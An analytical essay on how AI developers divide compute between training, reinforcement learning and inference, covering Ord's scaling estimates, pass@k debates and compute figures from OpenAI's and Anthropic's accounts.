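L = E + A/N^α + B/D_tokens^β + G/s^γ

The constants come from fitting the formula to 106 models. Training compute (6N × D_tokens) and inference compute (2Ns) each have a fixed limit, so a smaller model can draw more samples. Chinchilla, the usual rule for pre-training, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the same limits, a model with 37 million parameters and about 3,100 tokens per parameter solved 49.9% of LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, with 27 samples. The best Chinchilla model had 455 million parameters, could draw only two samples, and solved 27.3%. The small models also did better on the other seven tasks.

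In 2023, overtraining looked like a way to save on inference. Roberts and colleagues show that a developer may do better by using the saved compute to draw more samples. But all of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a problem as solved if any sample was right, which assumes a perfect verifier. They also set separate limits for training and inference, so their result doesn't show how to divide a single budget between the two. They don't address Branwen's criticism that earlier work on overtraining ignored the option of training a large model and distilling it into a small one.

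### Why a developer might spend equal amounts on both

Epoch AI argues that a developer should spend roughly as much compute on training as on inference. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times as much training compute would let it reach the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute. It could then use 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20.

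More generally, let T be the compute for training and I the compute for all inference over the model's life. Suppose that β tenfold increases in training replace α tenfold increases in inference. Moving along this exchange by an amount t gives a total of

10^(βt) · T + 10^(−αt) · I

If the original split already minimizes total compute, the derivative of that total must be zero at t = 0. This gives βT = αI, so training's share of the total is α/(α + β). The table applies this rule to the measured exchange rates.

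| Source of the exchange rate | Tenfold steps of training (β) | Tenfold steps of inference (α) | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining, Villalobos and Atkinson | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Hex, Jones | 1 | 1.18 | 54% |
| Reasoning models, Ruiloba Portilla | 1 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Sampling with expensive checks, Villalobos and Atkinson | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Sampling with cheap checks, Villalobos and Atkinson | 3 | 6 | 67% |

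Even quite different exchange rates give shares between about a third and two thirds. One side would get ten times as much as the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it. The shares are approximate because the rule requires the exchange rate at the company's current position, and most of these rates are averages over a wide range.

The rule doesn't include the number of queries, although that number determines the break-even point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) models accuracy as 1 − exp(−a · C_train^α · C_test^β), where C_test is the compute per query and the exponents α and β measure how much each kind of compute helps. In that model too, the best share for training is the same for any number of queries, and only the compute per query changes. For example, a company with 10^24 FLOP for inference can use 10^15 on each of a billion queries or 10^21 on each of a thousand.

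But no known technique makes good use of 10^21 FLOP on an ordinary question. With few queries, extra inference stops helping long before inference spending matches training spending, so training takes most of the total. With a huge number of queries, the company may run out of ways to make answers cheaper, and inference takes most of the total. Epoch AI thinks its argument is most likely to fail because of such limits. The argument also assumes that the company can predict demand and that a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. However, chips often generate text less efficiently than they train, and compute bought later is usually cheaper.

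Equal spending on training and deployment wouldn't show which of Ord's scenarios is right. Epoch AI counts any inference that the developer uses to produce attempts or data as training, so half of the budget could go to training whether or not most of that half is spent running models.

### Which tasks favour which side

Training suits common, repeated tasks with checkable answers, such as repairing a program that fails its tests. Many customers ask for this, the tests can grade millions of attempts during reinforcement learning, and what the model learns from one program helps with others. D is also shared across abilities. If a training run improves a thousand kinds of programming task, only their combined number of queries has to be large enough to justify it, so the run can cover abilities that would be too rare to train for separately.

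For a problem that comes up once, inference at deployment almost always takes less compute than training the ability in. With the numbers from the first example, k could reach 5 billion before one answer took as much compute as distillation. An answer at a million times the normal compute would take 2×10^20 FLOP, or a five-thousandth of D. If the answer is valuable, such as a proof of an important theorem or a new chip design, the customer can easily justify the expense and can't wait months for the next model.

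Extra inference is worth buying only if the model has some chance of success, though. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model and finds that extra samples beat extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two OpenAI models released together is consistent with this. The larger one, trained with nine times the compute, gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, while the smaller one gained more on an easier benchmark. Using another simplified model, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds that training also makes later attempts more productive, so a developer should train more than a fixed exchange rate between training and inference would imply. Inference is therefore the better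 choice for "very hard" tasks that the model occasionally solves, but tasks it never solves require a better model.

A good verifier makes it possible to train an ability in with reinforcement learning, and it also makes it worthwhile to sample a million answers at deployment. Which option is cheaper then depends on how often customers ask.

A developer can also start with inference and train later. If it has already served a million amplified answers and is allowed to train on them, it needs no more compute to generate the data. Training at 3c per answer takes 3 million times c, which the developer recovers after about 30,000 more queries at k = 100. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives a theoretical account of training and search at deployment as two ways of using compute to get the same result, and treats o1 and R1 as combinations of the two.

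Falling inference prices make it more attractive to delay distillation. The developer pays for distillation in advance, while customers' queries arrive over months, as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold before most of the queries arrive, the developer needs almost ten times as many to recover the same expense. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the high price of a new ability may not last. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though his estimates vary enormously with the score and the method. Part of that fall comes from developers training smaller models for longer, which moves more of the work into training.

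## Do the gains come from better training or from longer answers?

Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers both more accurate and longer, so a higher score after training may come from the training itself or from the extra length. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's AIME score rose by 62 points and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. If the score would have risen as much with short answers, the gain required extra compute only during training. Otherwise, whoever runs the model must also spend extra compute on every request to get the full gain.

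In three essays from September and October 2025, Ord concluded that most of the gain so far had come from longer answers, and that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further.

### Separating the two effects

Let S_base(L) and S_RL(L) be a model's scores before and after reinforcement learning when its answers are L tokens long. If training also lengthens the answers from L₀ to L₁, the total gain is

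S_RL(L₁) − S_base(L₀) = [S_RL(L₀) − S_base(L₀)] + [S_RL(L₁) − S_RL(L₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from training with answers kept at their old length, and the second is the gain from longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. He plotted its scores against the logarithm of the tokens it used, drew a straight line through them, and measured how far below the line the base model fell.

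| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the trained model's longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had studied the same two models and credited about half of the gain to better training and half to longer answers. They measured the effect of training by switching off the model's thinking, but even then it wrote about twice as much as the base model, a difference that Ord's line corrects for.

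The estimate covers one model from one company, and Ord had to assume that Anthropic started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic improved the base model after that version, reinforcement learning contributed even less than he calculates. The straight line is also doubtful on OTIS Mock AIME, where scores came close to the end of the scale. An S-shaped curve gives training a larger share of the gain there, though still well under half.

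A bigger problem is that the split depends on which change comes first. Ord trains the model and then lengthens its answers. The same total can be written the other way round:

S_RL(L₁) − S_base(L₀) = [S_base(L₁) − S_base(L₀)] + [S_RL(L₁) − S_base(L₁)]

Models without this training make poor use of extra tokens. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only about four points. If the base model in Ord's comparison would have gained nothing on MATH from 30 times as many tokens, then counting longer answers first credits them with none of the 34 points and training with all of them. Neither order of counting is the right one, because most of the gain needs both changes. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long chains of thought. His result is therefore best read as a statement about who pays, since a customer who won't pay for longer answers loses 28 of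 the 34 points.

### What ten times more reinforcement learning buys

These figures describe the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. To find out what further training adds, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, read the slopes off OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3. The table's first two columns of numbers are his readings, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
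|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, longer answers | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100× |
| o1, more reinforcement learning | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | about 4,300× |
| o1 and o3, more reinforcement learning | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | about 7,400× |

Ord rounds the last two to 10,000×. His rule of thumb is that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, so ten times more reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as making answers three times as long.

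OpenAI removed the numbers from the o1 chart's compute axes, and a small misreading of the scale changes the estimates a lot. If the training axis covered a factor of 30 instead of 100, the slope would be about 22 points per tenfold increase, and going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 500 times the compute. The o3 chart gives nearly the same slope as Ord's reading of the o1 chart, which makes such a mistake less likely, but OpenAI didn't explain that axis either. All three rows also come from versions of a single exam. The training curves may also include some of the benefit of longer answers, in which case they overstate the gains from training alone.

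Ord found the threefold rule again in released models. To reach the same score, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. The comparison with GPT-5 is weak support, because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the pattern he is testing. Released models also differ in their base models and data, which, as he pointed out in the earlier essay, makes reinforcement learning look more useful than it was.

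Even at this rate, the training took little compute for the improvement it produced. If o1's total training took 1.01 times the compute of pre-training, and ten times more reinforcement learning raised this to 1.1 times, OpenAI would have added 9% to its training compute and got the same improvement as from tripling the length of every answer. Ord calls this a great deal, but it ends once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, because a further tenfold increase then multiplies the total by 5.5.

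The break-even method used for distillation shows how much the case for more reinforcement learning changes as its compute grows. Let P be the compute for pre-training and I the compute that the developer would otherwise use on answers over the model's life. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning saves two thirds of I. Increasing it from 0.01P to 0.1P takes an extra 0.09P, so it saves compute overall if I is more than 0.135P. Increasing it from P to 10P takes an extra 9P, so I has to be more than 13.5P.

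Ord also estimates what it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he equates this with 1,000 times more inference, and therefore with a million times more reinforcement learning. Jones's own rate, 15 times less search for every ten times more training, gives 225 times more inference and about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning. That is a twentieth of Ord's figure, but still far out of reach for a company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

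This doesn't mean that developers should stop scaling up reinforcement learning. If two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute can replace one in inference compute, the previous section's rule for splitting a budget allocates a third of the compute for the two to reinforcement learning. Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, arrive at the same 1:2 split between reinforcement learning and inference, with perhaps 3:1:2 once pre-training is included as the first term.

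### Little information per attempt

The returns may be low because a model learns little from each attempt. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares the information available in pre-training and in RL. In pre-training, the model is shown the correct next token at every step. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes some 16 bits of information. A well-trained model can already guess most of the text, so each token gives it about 3 bits.

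In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns a single fact. If it succeeds with probability p, that fact carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and only 0.14 bits when p is 2%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes a million tokens, which brings the maximum down to a millionth of a bit per token.

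R1-Zero shows that this count is a poor guide to ability. Its 5.3 million attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, less than one megabyte. At 3 bits per token, the pre-training of its base model supplied about eight million times as much. Yet its AIME score rose 62 points during this training. Ord himself warns against reading too much into the ratio, because it compares upper limits, rewards for partial success could carry more information, and knowing whether a problem has been solved is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty web comment.

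He suspects that reinforcement learning improves models less broadly than pre-training did. Pre-training improved them on thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, while reinforcement learning improves them on the tasks the laboratory chose to train on. If so, a gain on a mathematics or programming benchmark is now weaker evidence of improvement in other areas than it used to be.

In the forum discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), a reader pointed out that scarce information can't by itself explain the shallow slopes. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much compute at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift right but keep its slope. The curve flattens only if the information per unit of compute falls as training goes on.

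Answers that lengthen during training would make scores rise more slowly with training compute. Ord noted that R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, or about one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, total compute grows with n². A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more steps, and a score that rises with log n rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute as with log n. Ord agreed that this could explain part of what he had found, or even all of it under some large assumptions.

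The other cause the reader suspected was overfitting to too few problems, which developers can reduce by collecting more. He expected reinforcement learning to need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pre-training, while Ord's estimate implies three times as many. Matching the gain from 100 times more pre-training would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, rather than a million times more. The reader's estimate is a guess, but he bases it on a mechanism, whereas Ord's figure of a million comes from extending a straight line well past the data.

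### Higher ceilings and bigger tasks

Another participant in the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* thought Ord was looking at the wrong part of the curve of scores against answer length. He argued that longer answers are the more efficient way to improve while scores are still rising with length, but that scores eventually level off, and the purpose of training is to raise that level. He asked whether Grok 4's pre-trained model could match the finished Grok 4 if it got 100 times more inference compute.

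Ord replied that training does make longer answers useful, and that most of its benefit comes from this, but that customers still have to pay for the length. He and the critic largely agree about the mechanism, but the critic expects people to pay much more for models that can finish much longer tasks, while Ord doubts that most consumers will. Ord also conceded that one sentence in his conclusion, which described reinforcement learning as close to its limit, was stronger than he had intended.

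Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer output isn't always less economical, since people also take longer over bigger tasks. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model does an hour of someone's work for $5 when the person would charge $50, and a later model does ten hours' work for $50 when the person would charge $500. The bill is ten times higher, but the model still costs a tenth as much as the person. Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for cases where a model uses more compute to do the same task better, such as spending $40 on the one-hour job, because this can't go on for long before hiring a person is cheaper.

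Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was not inference scaling by this definition, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception. Its charts illustrate the argument with made-up data, so they are not evidence for it. A commenter suggested checking whether the cost of the longest tasks that models can do doubles faster than the length of those tasks. Ord tried something similar with figures from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. He reported in his discussion thread with Tremlett that he had found only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

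The objection is weaker against Ord's study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord compared answers to the same exam questions, so the tasks didn't get bigger.

### How far reinforcement learning has already scaled

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

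Epoch AI had few figures on how much compute reinforcement learning uses. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 FLOP for it, less than 1% of the pre-training compute of the model it came from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP, under 0.01%. But both models first learned from solutions written by other companies' reasoning models, so part of their reasoning ability came from training those companies had already done. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were moving towards spending hundreds of millions and billions.

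The date depends heavily on the starting estimate of compute. Reaching 10^26 FLOP from the estimate of 6×10^23 for R1 takes 2.2 tenfold increases, or 7 to 11 months at three to five months each. It takes 9 to 18 months from the 3×10^22 to 10^23 FLOP that DeepSeek's later figures imply. Epoch AI also warned that developers could run out of suitable problems before they ran out of chips.

xAI claimed to have got there within two months of the forecast. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, showed reinforcement learning taking about as much compute as pre-training. The chart had no numbers. If xAI was counting chip time, the share in FLOP would be smaller, since chips tend to do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning.

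It's hard to tell how much the extra reinforcement learning improved Grok 4, because outsiders would need a version trained with less of it for comparison. Ord judged in October 2025 that the leading companies' reasoning models were roughly on par, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not yet reached xAI's proportion of reinforcement learning. On that view, the extra training gave xAI no clear lead. The returns may have been low, or xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than companies with more experience.

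Ord has since revised his forecast. In October he expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in compute before cheap scaling ended. By February 2026, in an exchange he published with Tremlett, he saw room for one tenfold increase before reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training, and for another after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford a training run ten times larger. He expected noticeable slowing from 2027 onwards.

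### Fitting the whole curve

A straight line on a logarithmic chart must eventually flatten, because no model can score above 100%. Ord acknowledges that his lines are presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere fitted such curves in October 2025, in a paper known as ScaleRL after the training recipe it proposes. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* calls predicting the learning curve a poorly kept secret of the leading laboratories, simple in concept but hard to copy.

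The curve has the form

S(C) = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where S₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A the level at which scores stop rising, C_mid the compute at which half of the possible gain has arrived, and B the steepness. Take a model that starts at 15% and can reach 90%, with B = 0.5. Between a tenth of C_mid and ten times C_mid, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points, and the curve looks straight. The next adds 11 points, and the one after that fewer than 5.

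Two training methods can therefore look equally good in small experiments but end at different levels, or one can lead early and fall behind later. A developer who can estimate A from the first part of a run can decide whether the rest is worth paying for. Before the paper *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the field produced many minor changes tested at minimal scale, often with contradictory results, according to a 2025 commentary with the same title. The best earlier work was probably Nvidia's ProRL, which trained for much longer than usual but didn't compare how different methods scale.

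Returns on any one benchmark follow an S shape, so they eventually fall below Ord's straight line. But a curve that flattens near the top of AIME may only mean that the exam has become too easy, and that scores on a harder test would still be rising. Ord's million-fold extrapolation from a single exam can't account for either effect.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model produce on its first attempt solutions it would have found once in a hundred attempts without the training. To test this, researchers give the base model and the trained model k attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct, a measure called pass@k.

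A team at Tsinghua University ran such tests in 2025. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. The team concluded that current methods mostly make existing abilities more reliable and narrow the range of solutions a model will try.

With 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), a base model can solve more problems at least once than a trained model does, even though it's much worse at any single attempt. A base model that solves a problem only 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. A trained model that has settled on one approach may solve most problems almost every time but never solve a few of them.

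A model can also succeed by luck. On AIME, 256 blind guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time, so one correct answer in 256 attempts is poor evidence that the model can do the mathematics. Tests with proofs or program checks are therefore more informative.

Critics also doubted that small experiments represent what the leading companies do. On a mathematics benchmark other than the one used for training, a trained model could still be ahead of its base model at 256 attempts. ProRL reported that its trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt, and it attributed earlier negative results partly to stopping training too soon. Commercial models train on a much wider range of tasks than either study used. The o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 still rose when it got 1,024 samples per puzzle, so heavy reinforcement learning hadn't left it with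 only one way of solving each puzzle.

Even if the Tsinghua team is entirely right, reinforcement learning moves work from deployment into training, so the dispute matters less for cost than it first seems. If training raises the success rate from 2% to 60%, a customer with a verifier avoids almost all of the attempts, and a customer without one gets an answer that a vote would usually have missed before. In that case, though, reinforcement learning couldn't raise the ceiling for a customer with a perfect verifier and a large budget.

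### Newer models and larger budgets

The diminishing returns visible in o1's charts have continued. Ruiloba Portilla found them among the models released in each half-year he studied, and in most of these periods the models that used the most tokens didn't score highest.

His data also show newer models scoring higher than older ones with the same number of tokens. Longer answers can't explain that part of the progress, so it has to come from better training of some kind, whether reinforcement learning, better data or a stronger base model. From older to newer models, the rate at which scores rise with extra tokens fell steadily on AIME and went up and down on other benchmarks. So the newer models mostly start from a higher score and keep improving over more tokens, without gaining more from each additional token.

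Ord's shares of 63–92% describe a single step in early 2025, from one ordinary model to the first reasoning model built on it, so it is risky to apply them to the models of late 2026. A developer can take that step only once. Later generations start with long chains of thought, and the effect of further training depends on how much it raises scores at a given length and how much it extends the useful length. Ord called these two effects the most important thing to measure next, and noted that people inside the companies could easily measure them. Anyone outside would need two versions of a model that differ only in their reinforcement learning, with scores for each at several answer lengths.

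Further training also takes more compute than it used to. Reinforcement learning took little compute in the first reasoning models (for R1, 1–3% of pre-training), but about as much as pre-training in Grok 4 six months later, if xAI's chart is right. In October 2025, Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far behind. The exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference may well be unchanged, but scaling up reinforcement learning at that rate now takes a large amount of compute, whereas in 2024 it took little.

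The old curves also stop short of the budgets developers now use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of a million tokens, the most text it can process at once. When a chain of thought outgrows the window, software has to replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. Ord guesses that scores rise somewhat more slowly beyond that point because the model can no longer access its earlier work in full.

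A developer could try to avoid this by running ten agents that write 900,000 tokens each. But the agents can't read all of each other's work without filling their own context windows, so they also have to exchange summaries. Ord thinks large groups of agents may become competitive with a single long chain of thought once the chain needs a lot of compaction. Existing measurements already include what agents lose by sharing summaries, but not yet what a single model loses by repeatedly summarising its own work.

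## Where do AI companies spend their compute?

According to accounts that became public in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both spend more on research and development than on serving customers. This alone doesn't put them in Ord's training scenario, because research budgets also pay for pre-training, experiments, failed runs and internal use. Neither company has published how much it spends on generating rollouts or synthetic training data. At Anthropic, that share could be anywhere from less than a thousandth to about two fifths of all compute spending, depending on assumptions that outsiders can't check.

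### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron says the Financial Times independently verified. In 2025, OpenAI recorded $19.18 billion in research and development expenses and $7.5 billion in "cost of revenue", the cost of delivering products to customers. Both figures include costs other than compute. For example, research and development normally includes researchers' pay.

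OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing power, are a better guide. They came to $17.2 billion in 2025, of which OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Zitron infers from the label that the research and development sum is most likely the cost of training models. The payments don't cover all of OpenAI's compute, since it also rents from other companies. The $6.05 billion may also include part of the revenue share OpenAI owes Microsoft under their partnership, and that share doesn't pay for compute.

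Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Its cost of revenue in the same periods was $1.02 billion and $2.38 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) concludes that serving paying customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first period and at most 27% in the second. These are upper limits because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute.

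| Company, period and type of spending | Serving customers | Research and development | Serving share | Source of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, all costs | $2.65 billion | $7.81 billion | 25% | Audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025, all costs | $7.50 billion | $19.18 billion | 28% | Audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | $6.05 billion | $10.59 billion | 36% | Audited accounts |
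| Anthropic, first half of 2025, compute | at most $1.02 billion | at least $1.20 billion | at most 44% | Press estimate from the filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, compute | at most $2.38 billion | at least $5.93 billion | at most 27% | Press estimate from the filing |

OpenAI's serving share is a percentage of the two amounts shown, while Anthropic's is a percentage of all its compute spending, which also includes free access to its Claude models.

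Most of the growth in spending also went to research. Anthropic's compute bill rose by $6.6 billion between the two half-years. On these figures, about a fifth of the increase went to serving paying customers and about 70% to training, research and internal use. At OpenAI, research and development accounted for 70% of the combined increase in the two lines from 2024 to 2025, although research and development spending includes pay.

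Anthropic added third-quarter figures in an amendment on 2 November. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* puts compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter at $9.9 billion, more than the $7.33 billion that Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports for all of 2025. Dagens PS's Swedish article *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* cites the Financial Times for the claim that about 25% of Anthropic's capacity goes to paying customers. It doesn't give the period or the method, but the figure is close enough to 27% that it may be based on the same half-year.

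The podcaster Dwarkesh gives a higher estimate of serving's share in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and writes that the share is "certainly closer to 50% if not higher now", but gives no source for the second figure. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are consistent with a rise since 2024, but not with a share of half in 2025. At Anthropic, the maximum possible share for serving fell by 17 percentage points in a year. A share near half would fit Epoch AI's argument for roughly equal spending on training and inference, but both companies' accounts suggest a larger share for research.

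### Why serving customers looks small

The serving figures above exclude free users. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million of compute in the first half of 2026 and $119 million a year earlier. Adding this raises the ceiling on serving from 27% to 34% for 2026 and from 44% to 49% for 2025. These estimates are loose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts all of Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs in early 2025 at $120 million, so Tom's Hardware seems to have used nearly that whole amount as its upper limit for free access.

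Free use could make a bigger difference at OpenAI, because most ChatGPT users don't pay. OpenAI recorded $527 million of its 2025 payments to Microsoft as sales and marketing. If all of this was for free users' compute, serving accounted for 38% of the payments. If OpenAI also treated free users' compute from other suppliers as marketing, serving's share of its whole compute bill could be higher.

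Serving also costs much less per dollar of revenue than it used to. Anthropic's cost of revenue fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later, while its revenue grew 14-fold. At the old ratio, serving would have cost $14.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. So serving's share of compute can fall even as customers buy far more text.

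Part of that fall came from efficiency and part perhaps from customers choosing models with higher margins. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency. When prices fall, revenue can understate the growth in use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Better inference software has probably lowered the cost of generating training rollouts too, because a rollout uses the same kind of computation as a customer's answer.

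A shortage of chips has limited spending on serving. Anthropic says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Its spending on serving therefore reflects how much compute it chose to supply, which was less than customers wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that meeting all demand would have taken 50% more compute than Anthropic used for paying customers. If Anthropic had added enough chips to meet it, the upper limit on serving's share in the first half of 2026 would have been 35% instead of 27%.

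The shortage is also evidence of Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic had customers waiting and could have earned more revenue immediately by moving chips from research to serving. It still put most of its compute into research, presumably because it expected better models to be worth more than those sales.

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* describes how Anthropic runs chips from several manufacturers as one pool and assigns them where they are most productive. A chip that serves customers in the afternoon can generate training rollouts at night. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split, and it must assign the cost of idle chips to some activity. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so an unexpected rise in demand can quickly change each activity's share without changing the total bill much.

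Spending is also a poor measure of the number of chips. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute bill, on short-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying these cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. If they cost twice as much per chip (an invented figure), half of the money bought only a third of the capacity. Anthropic says it buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its existing capacity. If it counts this compute as serving customers, serving took a smaller share of the computing than of the spending.

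### What the research budget pays for

Final training runs, the ones that produce released models, use a small share of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI compared the estimated cost of these runs with all spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
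| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each released model by converting the computing work behind it into chip-hours at an assumed efficiency, then multiplying by an assumed rental price. It matched each spending period to models released about three months later, because a company pays for most research before the model comes out.

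These shares have wide margins of error. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI removed the Hailuo models' final runs but not the research behind them. Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would at least roughly double the cost of a given amount of reinforcement learning. The general finding still holds, since even 23.5% is a minority.

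The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, models that the company never releases, and synthetic data. Small experiments vary widely in how much inference they use. A company might train 50 small models to choose a pre-training recipe and generate almost no text, or it might test 50 reward systems for reinforcement learning and spend most of the chip time on rollouts. Both count as research and development, as does a large run that fails halfway through.

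Epoch AI also gives an example in which one company's inference produced another company's training data. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. That is about 16 times the number of samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Anthropic's accounts would show this compute as deployment, because Anthropic ran the inference as an ordinary service to a customer. MiniMax would have bought it as a service, so an outsider who counted only MiniMax's own chips would miss it.

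### Agents inside the laboratory

Internal use has grown quickly in 2026. Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) at once on one of its internal platforms. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic also stated in its amended S-1 filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

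None of these figures measures compute. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of research, so the 26% depends on the models' ratings and on how "leading" was defined. The share of code is easier to count, but one line that fixes a training run may take more thought than a thousand lines of routine tests.

Suppose 30,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second without pausing, using a model with 10^11 active parameters. Together they would write 1.5 million tokens per second (130 billion a day), which takes 3×10^17 FLOP per second. At 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, this would need 3,000 chips. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost roughly $53 million a year.

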